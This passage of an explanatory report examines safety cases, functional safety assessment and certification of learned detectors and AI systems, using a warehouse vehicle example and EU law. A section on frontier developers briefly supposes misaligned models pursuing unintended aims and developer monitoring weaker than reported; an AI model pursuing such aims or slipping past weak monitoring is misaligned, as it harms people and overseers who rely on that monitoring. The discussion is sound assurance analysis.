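Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that makes such doubts a formal part of the safety case. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain its main elements. A doubt that could overturn a step is a defeater, and the developers must either answer it or openly accept it as a residual risk. A side claim is a supporting statement that justifies a step. The method allows five kinds of step, all of which occur in the detector's case:

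| Step | In the detector's case | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion makes a claim more specific | "The braking function is safe enough" becomes "it fails on at most one occasion in 500" | The risk calculation is right |
| Decomposition divides a claim | The network gets half of the allowance, and the controller and brakes share the other half | The function can't fail in any other way |
| Substitution replaces a claim with a more useful one | "People on the route" becomes "people like those in the recordings" | The recordings resemble real use |
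| Calculation applies mathematics | 3,000 successes support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 | The encounters are independent |
| Evidence incorporation brings in a result | The report shows 3,000 successes | Someone judged each result correctly |

The side claim about the recordings fails because of the night cleaners. The short version states the same assumption in four words ("that resemble real ones"), which a reader could easily miss.

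Developers tend to look for evidence that their system is safe, so Assurance 2.0 has them look for reasons why it might not be. They should continue until no credible new information would overturn the judgement that it is safe. This standard is hard for a neural network to meet, because an encounter with an unfamiliar cart or jacket could overturn that judgement.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, also list practical weaknesses. The method has no settled way to measure confidence or manage remaining doubts, and no standard way to check that a case covers everything. To check coverage, they propose a grid that divides a vehicle's development into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release, then subdivides each phase. For each part, they ask about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment.

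In the warehouse, the headings "people" and "environment" might well have led someone to ask about the night shift. But these headings work like the guide words in HAZOP, so the result depends on who answers the questions. Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the resulting set of arguments complete.

They also point out that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams of a safety case only to document decisions they have already made. An assessor can check for this by asking which defeaters led to a change in the design.

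### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Lee and co-authors consider the classical safety case insufficient for generative AI because developers discover some abilities only after training, many tasks have no agreed right answer, and suppliers may change a model without notice. Lee and most of the others work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

Their 2026 proposal is a library of reusable parts. It classifies claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families, and permits overlaps. Templates show how to assemble these parts, and four patterns deal with recurring problems:

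- **Discovery:** the developers revise their claims as testing reveals new abilities.
- **Marginal risk:** they compare the system with whatever does the job now, because no right answer exists.
- **Continuous change:** they update the case whenever the system changes.
- **Thresholds:** they decide in advance which measured values would make the risk acceptable.

Lee and colleagues apply the proposal to a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Nobody can prove which bid is best, so a natural choice is to argue from marginal risk by comparing the system with human evaluators. Suppose two officials agree on the best bid in 80 of 100 tenders, and the system agrees with each official in 78. The system then agrees with the officials about as often as they agree with each other. But if both officials favour large, well-known companies and the system learned from their decisions, the comparison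 won't reveal the bias, because the baseline is biased too.

The pattern for continuous change is easier to recommend. It connects claims to measurements the company collects while the system is in use. The warehouse company could link its claim about the network to its monthly count of cold-store suits, so the claim lapses when the share of suits exceeds what the tests covered.

Lee and colleagues also envisage software for building safety cases, checking them and storing approved versions. Regulators or accredited third parties would use the checker to find gaps and confirm that the evidence is authentic. Such software could flag a missing test report, but the detector's safety case had a claim, an argument and genuine evidence, and it took someone who knew about the night shift to find the mistake.

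### The functional safety assessment

The functional safety assessor's job is to find such mistakes. Part 1 of IEC 61508 gives assessors access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant documents. They examine each phase of the safety lifecycle, judge how far it met the standard's objectives, and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. They must finish before the hazard exists, which in the warehouse means before the vehicle drives near people.

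An assessor checks the developers' work without repeating it, commonly by choosing a few hazards and following each one through the files. For the worker who kneels behind a dropped box, the assessor would look for the entry in the hazard analysis, the requirement that the vehicle stay still, the images of half-hidden people in the training data, and the test in which a volunteer knelt down. The assessor would also check that the tested network is the one on the vehicle, that the people who did the work were competent, and that someone acted on the recommendations from earlier assessments.

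The assessor has to be independent of the people who did the work. For the phases in which engineers specify and build the safety-related system, the minimum rises with the safety integrity level:

| Level | Who may carry out the assessment |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | Another person or another department |
| SIL 3 | Another department or another organisation |
| SIL 4 | Another organisation |

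Where the table offers a choice, the stricter option is more appropriate if the company has little experience with similar designs, the design is unusually complex, or the technology is new. A company's first learned detector meets all these conditions. At SIL 2 it should therefore have an assessor from another department, and at SIL 3 one from another organisation. For most other phases, the required independence depends on how many people an accident could kill or injure.

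A large manufacturer's own assessment group can count as "another organisation" if it has separate management and resources. A small company may need an outside assessor even at SIL 2 if its only machine-learning experts built the network. The assessor also needs to understand machine learning, since someone who has never trained a network may not think to ask how the team chose its recordings.

### What a product certificate covers

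exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor illustrates what a buyer gets. The Norwegian company Sonair makes the sensor, which detects people and objects near a machine so that the machine can go to a safe state. The certificate doesn't mention machine learning. Its main entries are:

| Entry | Meaning for the buyer |
|---|---|
| Systematic capability 2 | Sonair's design process met the requirements for SIL 2, so the sensor may serve in functions up to that level |
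| 150 dangerous undetected failures in a billion hours | The hardware fails dangerously and unnoticed about once in 760 years of operation |
| 95% diagnostic coverage | Automatic checks detect 95% of dangerous hardware failures |
| Hardware version 1.3.5, software version 2.0.0 | exida assessed these versions |
| Safety manual, version 1.1 | The manual is a mandatory part of the certification |
| Surveillance audit due on 27 January 2027 | exida checks again about seven months after issuing the certificate |

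The buyer has to calculate the SIL of the whole safety function, because the certificate does not give it. Suppose the warehouse company combined this sensor with its existing brakes, which fail dangerously twice in a million hours. If people cross the route every day, the scale for frequent demands applies, and the combined rate of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour would put the braking function in the SIL 1 band, even with a "SIL 2" sensor.

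The failure rates also cover broken hardware, not people whom a working sensor misses. exida limits the safety function to people and objects "larger than the device's detection capability" but gives no size. This limit would be much harder to describe for a neural network. Its safety manual would have to list the clothing, postures, lighting and carts for which the manufacturer has evidence, and the buyer would have to keep the warehouse within those conditions.

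TÜV IT attaches similar conditions to its certificate for a Leuze safety sensor. The customer has to follow the instructions for positioning, installing and configuring the sensor, and the manufacturer has to report even small modifications. Retraining a network would count as a modification.

A buyer should check which phases a certificate for a company's development process covers. For example, exida (2022) certified the functional safety management of one product group at Pepperl+Fuchs for work up to SIL 3, but only for phases 9 and 10 of the lifecycle, in which engineers specify and build the safety-related system. The certificate does not cover the hazard analysis, which comes earlier.

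### A SIL certificate for a learned detector

At least one learned safety function reportedly has a SIL certificate. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company Invanta says its NeuraSafe camera is the first camera sensor of its kind to meet SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. According to Brno Region, the local development agency's site, the system is a camera with a computing unit whose neural network analyses what is happening around a machine.

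According to the Czech trade magazine Technický týdeník, staff at a factory using NeuraSafe divide the area around a robot into zones. The robot slows down when someone enters the orange zone and stops when someone enters the red one. The magazine attributes the certificate to TÜV but doesn't specify which TÜV company issued it.

The case shows that a certifier was willing to approve a learned detector at the lowest level. It doesn't show how a certifier should make that decision, because neither Invanta nor the magazine gives a miss rate, the conditions of use or the assessor's reasons. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* notes that existing standards offer little guidance on which models, safety measures and metrics to use, so a second assessor could have asked for quite different evidence.

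As first designed, the warehouse vehicle needs SIL 2 for its braking function, so SIL 1 would not be enough. But the company could use a SIL 1 detector if it installed a gate or reduced the vehicle's speed.

Other AI cameras have certificates or safety features of a different kind. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* reports that a German accident-insurance body for the construction industry approved one camera in March 2025 under the body's own test principles. For a newer model, LUIS Technology's *World innovation* lists safe start-up, dirt detection and communication that meets ASIL B, one of the safety levels for car functions. These features make sure the camera is working and its messages arrive. They don't limit how often the network overlooks someone, so a buyer needs to ask which part of a product a safety grade covers.

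The car industry has so far certified processes. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles. It covers management processes at the development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned car maker. Although TÜV Rheinland requires evidence from datasets, models, tests and monitoring, the certificate does not cover any particular car.

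### Legal duties in the European Union

Whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor also depends on the law. On 20 January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive, under which exida examined the Sonair sensor. The new regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines with such systems built in. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard still has to involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out such assessments.

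The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, it means a component that keeps learning after delivery, so the rule wouldn't apply to the warehouse vehicle's network, whose parameters stay fixed. But the technical report TR 5469 already rules out continued learning inside a safety function, so the narrow reading would leave the rule with very little to cover. On a broad reading, the term includes any behaviour that comes from training. A manufacturer with a learned detector would be wise to ask a notified body well before January, since a mistake could keep the vehicle off the market.

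The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the Act sorts AI by risk and requires a conformity assessment mainly for high-risk systems, including those that companies outside the EU sell there. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment. For most listed purposes, the provider may do the assessment itself. An AI Act assessment can therefore be less independent than a functional safety assessment at SIL 1, which at least requires another person.

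These duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for regulated products. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendments also leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't face two overlapping procedures. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, urged lawmakers not to weaken the Act any further.

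The Act is also much less specific than a SIL. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) notes that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards are supposed to turn terms like this into testable requirements. Until they do, an assessor has to decide whether one missed person in 1,000 is appropriate, and the best basis for that decision is still a risk calculation like the one for the warehouse.

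### The TÜV scheme and TRUSTIFAI

Certifiers aren't waiting for the standards. The TÜV companies plan to start regular operation of a joint programme for certifying AI systems in 2027, as TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced on 26 November 2026. Their joint venture TÜV AI.Lab developed it. Companies can choose among three tests, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes:

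| Test | What the TÜV companies check |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements for systems that aren't high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a specific use and how the provider limits them, based on documents and site visits |
| AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties of the system itself, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs |

Only AI Assurance would produce new evidence about how often a network fails to detect people, so a buyer who sees "TÜV-certified" has to find out which test the system passed.

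Three organisations took part in the pilot phase: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, which works in nursing care. Their experience will help shape the final criteria. None of the three makes machines, so the pilots are weak evidence that the scheme would work for a detector that has to stop a vehicle.

Austria already has a comparable scheme. TÜV AUSTRIA, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz own a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI, which offers assessments under a scheme called TRUSTED AI. In Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, its developers set out three central requirements:

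1. The provider defines statistically where and on what the system will be used.
2. The provider derives minimum performance from the risks.
3. Testers check that performance on independent samples from the defined domain.

In the warehouse, the first requirement would mean describing who enters the route, when and how often, which should reveal the night cleaners. The second corresponds to the limit of one miss in 1,000, and the third to the 3,000 encounters. The scheme therefore comes closer to measuring what matters than a list of development techniques does. Schweighofer and colleagues report that providers often define the domain badly, let information from the test data leak into training, or fail to watch for changes after release. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) adds that even advanced developers found it very hard to document all this.

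Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the assessments are. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that TÜV AUSTRIA's full audit catalogue isn't public, and that the approach initially covered only low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples. TRUSTIFAI's press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), advertises the whole process, from analysing a system's shortcomings to independent certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. TÜV AUSTRIA co-owns TRUSTIFAI, so a customer should ask who keeps the advisers separate from the people who decide on the certificate.

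### Outside reviews of frontier developers

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have so far received little scrutiny of this kind. Suppose a developer claims in a risk report that misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and an outside evaluator reviews the claim.

The evaluator might conclude that the claim is probably true, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited rather than because the safeguards are strong. Internal examples that the developer left out of the published report might also show that the developer's monitoring is weaker than the report suggests.

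In a safety case, this conclusion would mean that the claim may be true but the argument for it is too weak. This matters because a claim that depends on limited abilities stops being valid when a more capable model arrives, whereas one that depends on proven safeguards could remain valid. The unpublished examples show why assessors need access to internal documents, as IEC 61508 requires. Someone who read only the published report would judge the monitoring too favourably.

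TÜV-Verband wants frontier models to undergo mandatory tests by public authorities, or by independent testers working on their behalf, before they enter the market. In a joint white paper with TÜV AI.Lab, the association extends this demand to tests during development and use. *Frontier-KI* explains that industrial testers would contribute their knowledge of factories, transport and energy supply. It also stresses that the proposal is a political demand and not yet a duty.

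The association's members would profit from such tests, but its argument about specialist knowledge is sound, because someone who tests only the model can't know what happens when it controls a press. Its case is weaker on competence in testing the models themselves. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for building up independent testing capacity, which suggests that Europe doesn't yet have enough.

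### Whether paying for a certificate corrupts it

The most common objection to certification is that manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. For example, in 2018 a subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared a mining-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil stable, under a contract with the dam's owner, Vale. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide, and TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

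Defenders of the system reply that accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers, and that certificates lose their value if the certifier is known to be lenient. Both mechanisms help, but customers who only need a certificate may not mind a lenient certifier, and a certifier's reputation suffers only after an accident or a leak.

A better reply is to change who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true values were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully,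 and the factories they audited polluted less.

The quality of a safety argument is harder to measure twice than pollution, but a second team could still repeat parts of an AI audit. It could recount the missed people in a sample of the warehouse recordings, or rerun some of the tests on a language model.

The method would suit frontier AI particularly well. Few companies develop the most capable models, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a large part of the market, and auditors could be under more pressure to please their clients than in Gujarat. The companies could pay into a fund, and a public body could appoint the auditors and pay them from it. TÜV-Verband's proposal for tests on behalf of the state would be a step towards this.

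### Whether a certificate lends false confidence

A certificate can do harm even when the assessor has been honest, because readers may think it covers more than it does. The magazine Technický týdeník, for example, reports NeuraSafe's SIL 1 certificate and concludes that people can regard a workplace under NeuraSafe's supervision as truly safe. But SIL 1 is the lowest of four levels and allows a function to fail up to once in every ten times it is needed. A worker who believes the magazine may step towards a moving robot and rely on the camera to stop it.

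Defenders of certificates usually reply that without them, buyers would have to rely on the manufacturer's own statements, which would be worse. In a survey of 1,009 people for TÜV-Verband, which Hesse summarises, only 6% trusted manufacturers most to check the safety of AI, while 55% preferred independent testing organisations. The survey shows that people want independent checks, but not that the checks work. A misleading certificate is dangerous because people trust the organisations that issue it.

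Technický týdeník makes a stronger case when it compares the camera with the fence it replaces. Technicians often defeat the lock on a safety fence by removing one half of the lock and fixing it permanently to the other, so the fence looks closed while people work inside. A fence can therefore create false confidence too, and compared with the protection a factory actually has, a camera that keeps checking the area may be an improvement even at SIL 1.

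Certifiers could prevent much of the misunderstanding by putting the limits next to the grade. In its certificate for the Sonair sensor, exida puts the warning about the whole safety function on the second page, where a purchasing manager may never see it. For the warehouse network, the first page could read: "Version 8 detected all 3,000 people in day-shift tests. It has not been assessed for night work. This certificate is no longer valid if the network is retrained."
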